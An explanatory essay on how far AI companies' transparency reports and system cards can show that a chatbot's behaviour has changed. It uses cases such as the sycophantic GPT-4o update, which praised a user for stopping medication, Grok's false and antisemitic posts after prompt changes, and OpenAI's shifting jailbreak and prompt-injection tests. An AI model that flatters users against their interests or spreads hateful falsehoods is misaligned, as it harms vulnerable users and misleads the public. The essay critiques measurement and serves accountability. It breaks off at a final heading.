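# What voluntary transparency reports from AI companies can and cannot reveal about behaviour change

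## The reports, and what it takes to show that a system has changed

Companies that run chatbots and recommender systems (the software that picks which posts or videos a person sees next) publish transparency reports, which are documents about how those systems behave or the rules that govern their behaviour. Some are tables of removed posts, while others contain hundreds of pages of safety tests. Regulators, journalists and researchers read them partly for signs that a system has changed, such as a chatbot flattering its users less than it did in the spring or a feed showing fewer violent videos than last year.

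Outsiders have few sources of evidence besides these reports. Anyone can talk to a chatbot or scroll through a feed, but only the company sees what happens across millions of conversations and screens. It therefore matters a good deal how much outsiders can conclude from a number that the company chose, measured and decided to publish.

### The kinds of report

Facebook launched its widely viewed content report in August 2021. It already offered CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which Pages drew the most likes, comments and reshares, and *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) presented the new report as a complement based on views. Each edition's data cover a single quarter of the main Feed in the United States, excluding advertisements. They consist mostly of top-20 lists, along with a breakdown of where posts in the Feed came from. According to the *Widely Viewed Content Report*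 (2026), recommendations from sources a person has no connection to made up 39.0% of views in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second. No law requires the report, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, published every quarter until the end of 2025 and now publishes twice a year. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company changed the schedule to match that of its compulsory European reports.

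Enforcement reports cover the content a platform removes and the content it misses. The main measure in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) is prevalence, the share of all views that are of rule-breaking content. Meta also reports precision, the share of removals that were correct, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. This report is also voluntary, and it has also gone from quarterly to twice-yearly. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires similar reports. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, online intermediaries must report on their content moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms and search engines at least every six months. These reports include the number of removals and the error rate of automated moderation, and have followed a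 common template since February 2026.

The same very large services, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also publish a systemic risk assessment. At least once a year, they must analyse the risks they create, such as illegal content and harm to minors, and describe what they have done about them. An independent auditor also examines each service every year, and the company must publish the audit report and the assessment together within three months of receiving the report. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that there were 28 such services by the end of August 2026. One of the newest is ChatGPT, the first chatbot on the list, which the Commission designated as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its duties start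 in January 2027. They consider it unsettled whether those duties will cover the ordinary chat function, which often answers without searching the web.

Model cards are older than today's chatbots. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it performs. They were responding to a pattern in which companies deployed models for tasks such as face recognition, and the people affected by the errors discovered them afterwards. The proposed card lists the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, its intended uses, the test data and the metrics, with separate results for different groups of people and combinations of groups. The cards were meant partly for tracking a model's performance over time. The worked examples were two single-task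 models, a detector of smiles in photographs and a filter for toxic comments. Google now publishes model cards for its Gemini chatbot models. Cards generally come out with a model rather than on a fixed date.

A chatbot product also includes system-level safeguards around the model, such as filters, classifiers, standing instructions and account rules. A system card is a longer document, usually published at launch, that describes a model together with these safeguards and the company's safety tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea and counts 22 Meta system cards, most of them on how Facebook and Instagram rank content. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, and Microsoft's "transparency notes" serve much the same purpose. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*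 (2026) points out that the term has no standard meaning. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described a product that routed each request to one of several models, and its main tests covered only some of them. Anthropic uses the term for a document about a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. The timing of system cards also follows releases. The index at OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists cards for new models and addenda for updates to old ones, such as an October 29, 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna.

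System cards began as a voluntary practice, but laws passed since 2025 require some of this reporting. California's SB 53, reproduced in the public AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A system card or model card that contains the required information meets this requirement. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI transparency laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

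The remaining category is statistics on real use, such as how many people use a product, what they use it for, and how often a certain kind of conversation comes up. The DSA requires online platforms to update their EU user numbers every six months, and OpenAI has disclosed that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026. These counts don't show what people used the product for. SB 53 requires developers to state a model's intended uses, but not its actual ones. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether and when to publish figures on actual use.

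Many of these documents are partly voluntary and partly compulsory. A transparency report is voluntary if no law requires it, or if a law requires it but leaves the content to the company. SB 53 leaves much of the content to the company. It requires every frontier developer to give some basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, so a chatbot's habit of flattering people falls far below the threshold. Even for catastrophic risks, the developer carries out its assessments under a framework that it wrote itself, which also sets out how it decides whether a model has changed enough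 to need a new report. Most of what a reader would want to compare from one system card to the next is there because the company chose to include it. The moderation figures under the DSA are the clearest exception, since an EU regulation fixes their format and categories.

### What counts as a change in behaviour

Behaviour change is a change in how often a deployed system does a given thing in the situations people put it in. When it builds up between announced releases, or when nobody announces it, the word for it is drift. The definition has two moving parts, which a formula keeps apart:

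R = Σ p(x) · q(x), summed over all situations x

Here R is the overall rate of the behaviour, such as the share of all conversations in which a chatbot gives harmful advice. The term p(x) is the share of use that falls in situation x, and q(x) is the chance that the system misbehaves in that situation. The company determines q through the model and the safeguards around it, but p depends on what people use the system for.

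Suppose 1% of conversations with a chatbot involve a person in distress, and the chatbot mishandles 10% of those conversations and 0.1% of all others. Some months later, the share involving a person in distress has risen to 3%, but both failure rates are unchanged.

| | Share of use (p) | Failure rate (q) | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: people in distress | 1% | 10% | 0.100% |
| Before: everyone else | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
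| **Before: total** | | | **0.199%** |
| After: people in distress | 3% | 10% | 0.300% |
| After: everyone else | 97% | 0.1% | 0.097% |
| **After: total** | | | **0.397%** |

R has doubled, from about 0.20% to about 0.40%, although nobody changed the system. The company ought to care that twice as large a share of conversations now goes wrong, but the rise doesn't show that an update made the chatbot worse. R can even rise while the system improves. If the company had cut the failure rate with distressed people to 5% over the same months, R would still have gone up, to about 0.25%.

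A published figure can also change while p and q stay the same, because the company only estimates R, usually by having people or software label a sample. If the labellers become stricter, the estimate rises even though R has not changed.

Meta's explanations of its own prevalence figures include all three kinds of movement. (For a feed, "misbehaving" means showing somebody a post that breaks the rules.) Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes this to large language models closing gaps in enforcement, which is a change in q. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% "due to real world events", which reads most naturally as a change in p, with more violent footage in circulation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity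 on Instagram "appeared to increase" at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because new training and workflows had altered how reviewers labelled the samples, which would make this purely a change in measurement.

These are the company's own attributions, and a change in measurement complicates the first. In March 2026 Meta also announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The fall in nudity on Facebook appears in those reports. If Meta kept to its plan, it began using language models for enforcement and measurement at about the same time, and readers cannot separate the two effects from a single prevalence figure.

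A company can show q more directly in two ways. It can publish the failure rate for each situation separately, which is close to the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues asked for. It can also run the same test on the old system and the new one. As long as the company keeps the test's mix of cases fixed, a shift in what real users do can't affect the score. In the example above, a test in which half the conversations involve people in distress would give a failure rate of 5.05% both before and after, correctly showing that the system had not changed. But the public never experienced a rate of 5.05%, and the test would not reveal the doubling that took place.

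### From a moved number to a changed system

Suppose a company's system card in the spring gives the share of flattering replies as 4%, and its card in the autumn gives 2%. The natural reading is that the chatbot now flatters people half as often. Spelled out, that reading is an argument with five premises:

1. Both reports describe the system that people were using at the time.
2. The company measured in the same way on both occasions.
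3. The quantity that it counted is the behaviour in question.
4. The cases that it tested resemble real use.
5. The company would have published the result whichever way it came out.

Therefore, a change in the reported number shows a change in behaviour.

Each premise rules out a different way the fall from 4% to 2% could mislead. The autumn figure might come from a snapshot (one fixed version of the model) that was never used in the product. The company might have changed its graders' instructions over the summer. The graders might have counted compliments, when the concern was that the chatbot agrees with false beliefs. Perhaps every test case was a single question, while the problem in practice arises in conversations that last for hours. Or the company might have run six tests of flattery and included only the one that improved in the card.

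If the first four premises held perfectly and the measurement had no noise, a fall in the number would show a fall in the behaviour, whatever the company's motives for publishing. The fifth premise is needed because real measurements are noisy. Among enough tests, a few will improve by luck, and a company that publishes only those will seem to make steady progress. Readers also tend to treat the published results as a fair sample of everything the company measured, which requires the fifth premise even when every figure is accurate.

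How much support each premise needs depends on the report. A prevalence figure comes from views by real users, so the first and fourth premises are fairly safe, but for the same reason the figure mixes p and q. A test score in a system card isolates the system, but someone then has to show that the system and the cases were the right ones. For both kinds of report, the conclusion leaves open why R moved, so attributing a change to the system also requires showing that p did not cause it.

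A report of no change needs the same premises as a report of change, because anything that can produce a false change can also hide a real one. In the example with people in distress, suppose the company had cut its failure rate with them from 10% to 3.4% while their share of use tripled. R would have stayed at 0.20% despite the large improvement. Stricter labelling can offset a real decline in the same way, and a test of the wrong version can show no change while the deployed version changes.

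Sample size matters more here too. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a test of 1,000 conversations should find about two failures, or about four if the rate doubles. But it will find four or more about one time in seven even if the rate hasn't changed. A test of that size could therefore easily miss a doubling, so a result of "no significant change" provides almost no information.

Often a company publishes no new figure and announces no change. The conclusion that the system stayed the same then depends almost entirely on the fifth premise. Silence is evidence for that conclusion only if the company was monitoring the behaviour and would have published what it found. This condition is hard to meet for drift, because companies publish system cards with launches and announced updates, and drift is by definition change that happens between them or goes unannounced.

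## Whether the report describes the system people use

The first premise is that both reports describe the system people were using at the time. This can be false even when every published number is correct, because the system behind a product or model name can change. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each update involved new training but kept the name GPT-4o, so a score for one version is weak evidence about the next.

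### What can change under an unchanged name

At least seven things can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its name. A launch document such as a system card covers some of them when it is published, but hardly any afterwards.

- The company can swap in a new snapshot. The launch document describes the one it tested before release, and later ones appear only if the company writes an addendum or a new card.
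- It can rewrite the system instructions (or "system prompt"), the text that it places ahead of every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such a change in January 2026, which made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A launch document reflects the instructions only if the company ran its tests with them in place.
- It can change the router, the software that picks which model answers. Until October 2025, ChatGPT's router sent signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which think before replying. OpenAI then updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and began sending those conversations there. Separate scores for each model don't show which of them a distressed person will get.
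- It can change the default effort, meaning how long a model reasons before it answers. The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) came from high effort, which the company described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Launch documents often give the effort setting, but the default can move later. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings on purpose and on a third by accident. The release notes cover all of this in an entry dated February 4, when OpenAI corrected the accident.
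- It can tighten or loosen the safeguards around the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and the company planned to keep reducing their effect on harmless users. The card describes the safeguards as they stood at launch.
- The product can carry a memory of a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A test that starts with an empty memory cannot detect this.
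- The hardware and software that run the model can develop faults, which no launch document can show if they appear later.

Several versions are often live at once, too. Companies release updates gradually and try out candidates on a small share of users, and a fault may affect only some servers. The overall rate of a behaviour is then an average over versions:

R = Σ w(v) · R(v), summed over all versions v

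Here w(v) is the share of use that version v handles, and R(v) is how often that version misbehaves. Suppose the intended version gives a bad answer 2% of the time, while a faulty one handles 16% of requests and gives a bad answer 20% of the time. The overall rate is 0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 20%, or about 4.9%. A system card that reported 2% would still be right about the version the company tested.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

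OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing the user ahead of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users posted. One user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

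OpenAI had tested the update in four ways. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. It had experts talk to the model. It ran safety tests, mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but also on some high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts found that it "felt" slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the experts' unease.

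The public learned very little of this at the time. The April 25 release note described better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI was not sharing updated benchmarks, saying the improvements were hard to quantify. OpenAI also published no system card, because it wrote those for big launches. A card might not have helped, since the company had no sycophancy score to include.

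By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to at least three systems: the old version, the update, and the update with revised instructions.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, was far more informative. OpenAI trains the model by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, and the update had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown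 Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Neither of OpenAI's explanations separates the effect of the system message from the effect of the training, or gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. Georgetown Law found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

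In the May statement, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, whether "subtle" or not, and to explain the known limitations of each.

Its release notes give a rough idea of how well it kept the last two. About a month later, on June 6, it withdrew a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The withdrawal notice is the only entry for that snapshot. The record then improved, and by 2026 even an update that mainly cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" had its own entry. But the entries for the February, March and May 2026 updates to the Instant models describe improvements to tone and clarity without measurements, and they mention no drawbacks in the models' behaviour.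 In late August 2026 the notes also had no entry for the new default models introduced in ChatGPT on August 6, although OpenAI had published a system card for them. Someone who wants to know when ChatGPT changed has to consult several documents, and will often find a date but not the size of the change.

### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, a change to the system instructions of Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, led it to make false claims about a "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI wrote that someone had made the change without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring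 and began publishing Grok's system instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had obtained such extensive access or why nobody had noticed at first.

Publishing the instructions was an unusually direct form of transparency, but it failed within two months. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated the public instructions over the July 4 weekend so that Grok would "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. Anyone who had been following the GitHub page had an obvious reason to suspect the update.

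xAI blamed something else. Its account, which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), is that an update on the night of July 7 to code that fed into the bot had accidentally brought back a set of obsolete instructions. They were live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran experiments on the instructions to find the responsible lines, one of which described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison checked that line against the public record. As Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out, it appeared nowhere in the history of the instructions that xAI had published. The company was updating the page by hand, and he recommended that it do so automatically whenever it deployed new instructions.

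The text published on GitHub was not the text Grok was running on when the difference mattered most. The public change of the July 4 weekend may still have contributed, since it resembles the line that xAI blamed, but outsiders have only xAI's account of how much each mattered. A reader who relied on GitHub alone would have had an incomplete list of causes and no way of knowing that it was incomplete.

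Most companies don't go even this far. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight developers in *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and found that only xAI and Anthropic were publishing the system instructions of their leading chatbots. Anthropic logs its changes, but the log covers Claude's website and mobile apps and excludes the API, through which other developers use the model. It also omits the descriptions of the tools available to Claude. Policies on system instructions are limited too. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that xAI's risk management framework of August 2025, a few weeks after the second incident, contained no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the instructions.

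### Claude's faults

A model can also get worse when its developer has changed neither its training nor its instructions. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of degraded answers. Anthropic, which runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, eventually found three overlapping faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes. One misrouted some requests, including 16% of those to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. Another, a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's AI chips, corrupted the output of three models. The third, a flaw in the compiler that translates the model's calculations into code the chips can run, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

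Anthropic took some time to work out what had gone wrong. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault to August 5. The company described two faults there on September 9, added another affected model on September 12, and on September 17 published a full technical account of three faults. It said detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs. It also said it never lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand, but a deliberate reduction and a routing error can look much the same from the outside.

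Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, to be run in more places. About seven months later it had a similar episode to explain. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products:

- On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It informed users with a message in the product, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
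- On March 26 it introduced a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen at every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had done things. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between tool uses to 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then turned up a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

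Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The API was unaffected, so an outside researcher who checked Claude through it in those weeks would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code were getting worse results from the same models. The third change coincided with the launch of Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, so anyone who tried the model in Claude Code that day used it with an instruction that Anthropic withdrew four days later.

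All the faults and failures described here came to light because they were bad enough for people to post about them publicly or for the company's own monitoring to detect them. They lasted from a few hours to about five weeks. A slight or gradual change might provoke no complaints and leave no record, so these cases are weak evidence of how common unreported changes are or how long they usually last.

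### Naming the version

OpenAI's recent documents deal with part of this problem. On August 6, 2026, the company gave ChatGPT new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Codex (its programming tool) and ChatGPT Work stayed on the earlier versions. Because the model names did not change, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) labels the versions "July" and "August" and states which product uses which.

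The scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, show that the labels matter. These scores are adjusted for answer length.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 54.0 |

A reader who ignored the dates would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had lost 6.5 points in a month. But the August version did not replace the July version. It replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's model for everyday conversations, so for people who had been using that model the relevant change is a gain of 15.6 points. (The effort settings behind the two Sol scores may differ as well.)

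OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest effort setting available in the product, because the vast majority of people use it that way. These tests match ordinary use better than the high-effort scores from GPT-5's launch, but they don't cover paying users who turn the effort up.

The safety tests still differ from the product in one deliberate way. OpenAI tests the model for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, which is a sensible way for a developer to check that the model itself behaves acceptably. But the results don't show how the deployed system behaves. For instance, the August version of Sol did worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI applies an extra safeguard in ChatGPT to stop graphic material from reaching users. The score covers only the model, and there is no corresponding figure for what gets through the safeguard.

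On self-harm, the card reports that the August Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in long simulated conversations with difficult users. But when OpenAI tried the model on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses. The company wrote that it would investigate the disparity. The safeguards could explain it, or the simulated conversations could be unlike real ones, but a reader cannot tell which.

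Dated labels help only if the company uses them consistently. The August card compares the new models with the "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update", but OpenAI's release notes list no June update to that model, only one on May 28, which may or may not be the same update. OpenAI also discloses that its recent cards take comparison scores for older models from recent snapshots, so the "GPT-5.5" in a new card may not be the version described in GPT-5.5's own card.

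OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) was also useful but late. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The addendum compares the August 15 and October 3 versions by name and reports large gains on difficult test cases, but it appeared on October 27, 24 days after the update. Until then, the public had only a release note describing what OpenAI intended, without measurements of the results. That delay was more than four times as long as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use.

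### When the law requires a new document

Two sets of rules now require companies to report on some updates. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires a report on a new or substantially modified model by the day of release, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). OpenAI's August card would meet that deadline because it came out on the day of the release. A report published 24 days after an update would miss it if the update counted as a substantial modification.

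Large developers set their own threshold for when a change to a model requires a report. The requirement also concerns the model itself. A new router, a shorter thinking time, a rewritten system instruction or a serving fault leaves the trained model unchanged, so on a natural reading none of them requires a report.

Companies can choose to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" on each model that poses systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must go through the code's risk process before releasing or significantly updating such a model. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), they also commit to updating the report if something materially undermines their case for accepting the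 model's risks, such as further training that changes its behaviour. Like SB 53, this part of the code applies to models rather than whole AI systems, but it goes slightly further by requiring the Model Report to include the system prompt. (The Digital Services Act has a separate trigger, for new platform features likely to have a critical impact on risks.) According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

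Neither set of rules was in force in April 2025. Even if both had been, the GPT-4o update would probably not have led to a useful public document. SB 53 would have required a report only if GPT-4o qualified as a frontier model, which is uncertain because OpenAI has not published how much computing it used for training. OpenAI would also have had to judge the update a substantial modification, and it has written that it expected the update to be "fairly subtle". Even then, the report would not have had to mention flattery, which is far below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk.

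The case under the EU code is somewhat stronger. New training did change the model's behaviour, and Chan points out that the code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so a regulator could argue that this covers a chatbot that encourages delusions. But OpenAI had no test result before the launch that undermined its view of the risks, and it withdrew the update within days of discovering the problem. Moreover, any report would have gone to the AI Office, so users might never have seen it.

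### The cost of documenting every update

Companies can reasonably reply that they change their products constantly, and that a full report on each change would be expensive and bury the important ones. For the July release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, for one automated search for ways around the safeguards. Repeating that for an update to reduce teaser phrases would be excessive. Small differences in behaviour are also hard to describe. In an August 2024 release note, OpenAI said it would like to explain exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that how to measure and communicate this was still a research problem.

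A compromise of full reports on big changes and none on small ones would require companies to sort the changes in advance, which they have done badly. In three cases, the size of the intended change poorly predicted its effect. OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update was subtle, the instruction that made Claude Code worse was two sentences long, and xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to three lines.

Companies could avoid having to sort changes by publishing a plain dated log. It would list each new snapshot, each change to the instructions, the router, the default effort or the safeguards, and the products affected. Companies presumably keep such records already, since they need them to undo an update. The log would contain no measurements, but outsiders could match their own tests and complaints to its dates. Some entries would have to be vague, because details of safeguards can help people evade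 them.

A log would still not have included the Claude faults or Grok's obsolete instructions, since the companies didn't know about them. Only regular measurement of the live product can detect changes like those. Chan proposes that developers publish the results in periodic reports or on a continuously updated page. Some of these measurements already exist. OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini snapshot in June 2025 because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content in less than a week. OpenAI announced the withdrawal and the reason but didn't publish the figures.

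## Whether two reports can be compared

The second premise is that the company measured in the same way both times. For safety tests of chatbots, this rarely stays true for long. Nearly every new model may get full marks on a test that distinguished between last year's models. The company then writes a harder test, so the old and new scores measure different things.

### Why safety tests wear out

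A test is saturated when recent models all score near the maximum on it. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test results, gives saturation as one reason the company keeps changing its methods.

When a model fails only 0.2% of the time, as in the earlier example, a test of 1,000 requests is too small to show even a large change. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often, the company would need more than 20,000 requests per model. It could use far fewer if it wrote harder requests. If the old model fails 20% of them and the new one fails 10%, about 200 per model are enough.

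A saturated test can still reveal failures. If a new model complied with 50 out of 1,000 easy requests for forbidden content, something would obviously have gone wrong. Retiring the test therefore makes it more difficult to tell whether a system has got worse. A harder test would probably catch the same failure, but it has no history of near-perfect scores for comparison.

### OpenAI's tests for forbidden content

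OpenAI has replaced its main test of this kind at least once since early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, already included a "challenging" set of requests alongside an easier standard set. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on the challenging set 85% of the time.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) covers a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The model scored perfectly in six of the standard set's eight categories, and its lowest score was 98.8%. OpenAI wrote that the set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes and said it would soon stop publishing the results. The same card introduced the Production Benchmarks, a harder set of conversations with several rounds of messages.

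On requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, ChatGPT agent scored 100% on the standard set and 82.6% on the newer Production Benchmarks. The older model o3 did worse on the Production Benchmarks, scoring 73.9%. But someone who compared the standard score with a Production Benchmarks score from a later system card could easily conclude that OpenAI's models had become much less safe.

OpenAI published both sets side by side for a while. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, still included the standard set and again called it saturated. The overlap helped readers avoid the mistake, but it began after the old test had saturated, which was too late to convert old scores into new ones. That conversion requires models that score differently on both tests. The old scores were all near 100%, while the new ones ranged from 67.2% (o3 on threatening harassment) to 98.9% (ChatGPT agent on extremism).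 Scores on the challenging set could still rise, so it might have worked better for the conversion, but the July card doesn't use it.

### OpenAI's jailbreak tests

Results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, are even harder to follow. In May 2025, OpenAI used StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark, to score models against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. Two months later, it reported StrongREJECT results as a plain share of safe answers, which was between 98.7% and 99.6% for ChatGPT agent.

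The name stayed the same, but the two measures can give very different results. If two out of 20 techniques always get unsafe answers from a model and the rest never do, the model scores 90% across all 20 techniques but zero against the most effective 10% of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) then replaced StrongREJECT with a test in which an attacker holds a conversation with the model, adapts to its answers and escalates. OpenAI ran three models on the new test and found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

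In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* added a fixed set of attacks alongside the conversational ones. In the category of high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of these attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. The published figures for resistance to jailbreaks therefore run from about 99% in 2025 to 5.8% and then to 97.3%, but the drop came from the change of test rather than a collapse in any model's resistance. OpenAI had generated the new attacks specifically to break its earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly, and the size of Astra's lead partly reflects that choice.

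New tests can quickly become too easy as well. The same card drops two older tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or email that try to hijack the model) because recent models had saturated them. Their replacements first appeared in the GPT-5.6 card in July. By September, Astra scored 99.99% on the part that checks whether a user can override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI called that part saturated too.

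### Comparing models within one card

To deal with these breaks, OpenAI runs older models on the current tests and prints their results next to the new model's. It warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. Comparing models within one table is usually much safer, since both were tested on the same cases and scored by the same grader.

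Readers still need to check a report's notes before comparing its scores. One OpenAI system card has a table of results in different languages that includes an older model, deep research. OpenAI had made its grader stricter since testing deep research but did not adjust that model's scores. It disclosed that the stricter grader would have lowered them by about 3%, so readers can make the correction. In the same card, o3 makes fewer factual errors than in the card published at its launch, because this time OpenAI let it browse the web.

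Re-running the old model creates a subtler problem for anyone interested in drift, because OpenAI tests its latest version. Write A₁ for the old model's failure rate at launch, A₂ for its failure rate when the new model comes out, and B for the new model's. Then:

B − A₁ = (B − A₂) + (A₂ − A₁)

The new card gives the first bracket. The second is the drift, and no card gives it.

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time at launch, gets worse through small updates until it fails 14% of the time, and is then replaced by a model that fails 12% of the time. The new model's card will correctly report an improvement from 14% to 12%. A reader who follows a series of such cards will see each model improve on the last, even though the current model fails more often than the first one did at launch.

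OpenAI writes that an old model's scores in a later card may "vary slightly" from those at launch. The difference could come from an update to the model, a change in the test or chance. The cards don't separate these causes, so comparing the old model's score in both cards doesn't give the missing margin of error.

OpenAI avoided this problem in its October 2025 addendum on people in distress. It created new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and ran both dated versions of the model on them. To do this routinely, OpenAI would only have to keep the launch version of each model and include its results in later tables.

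### A break that readers can repair

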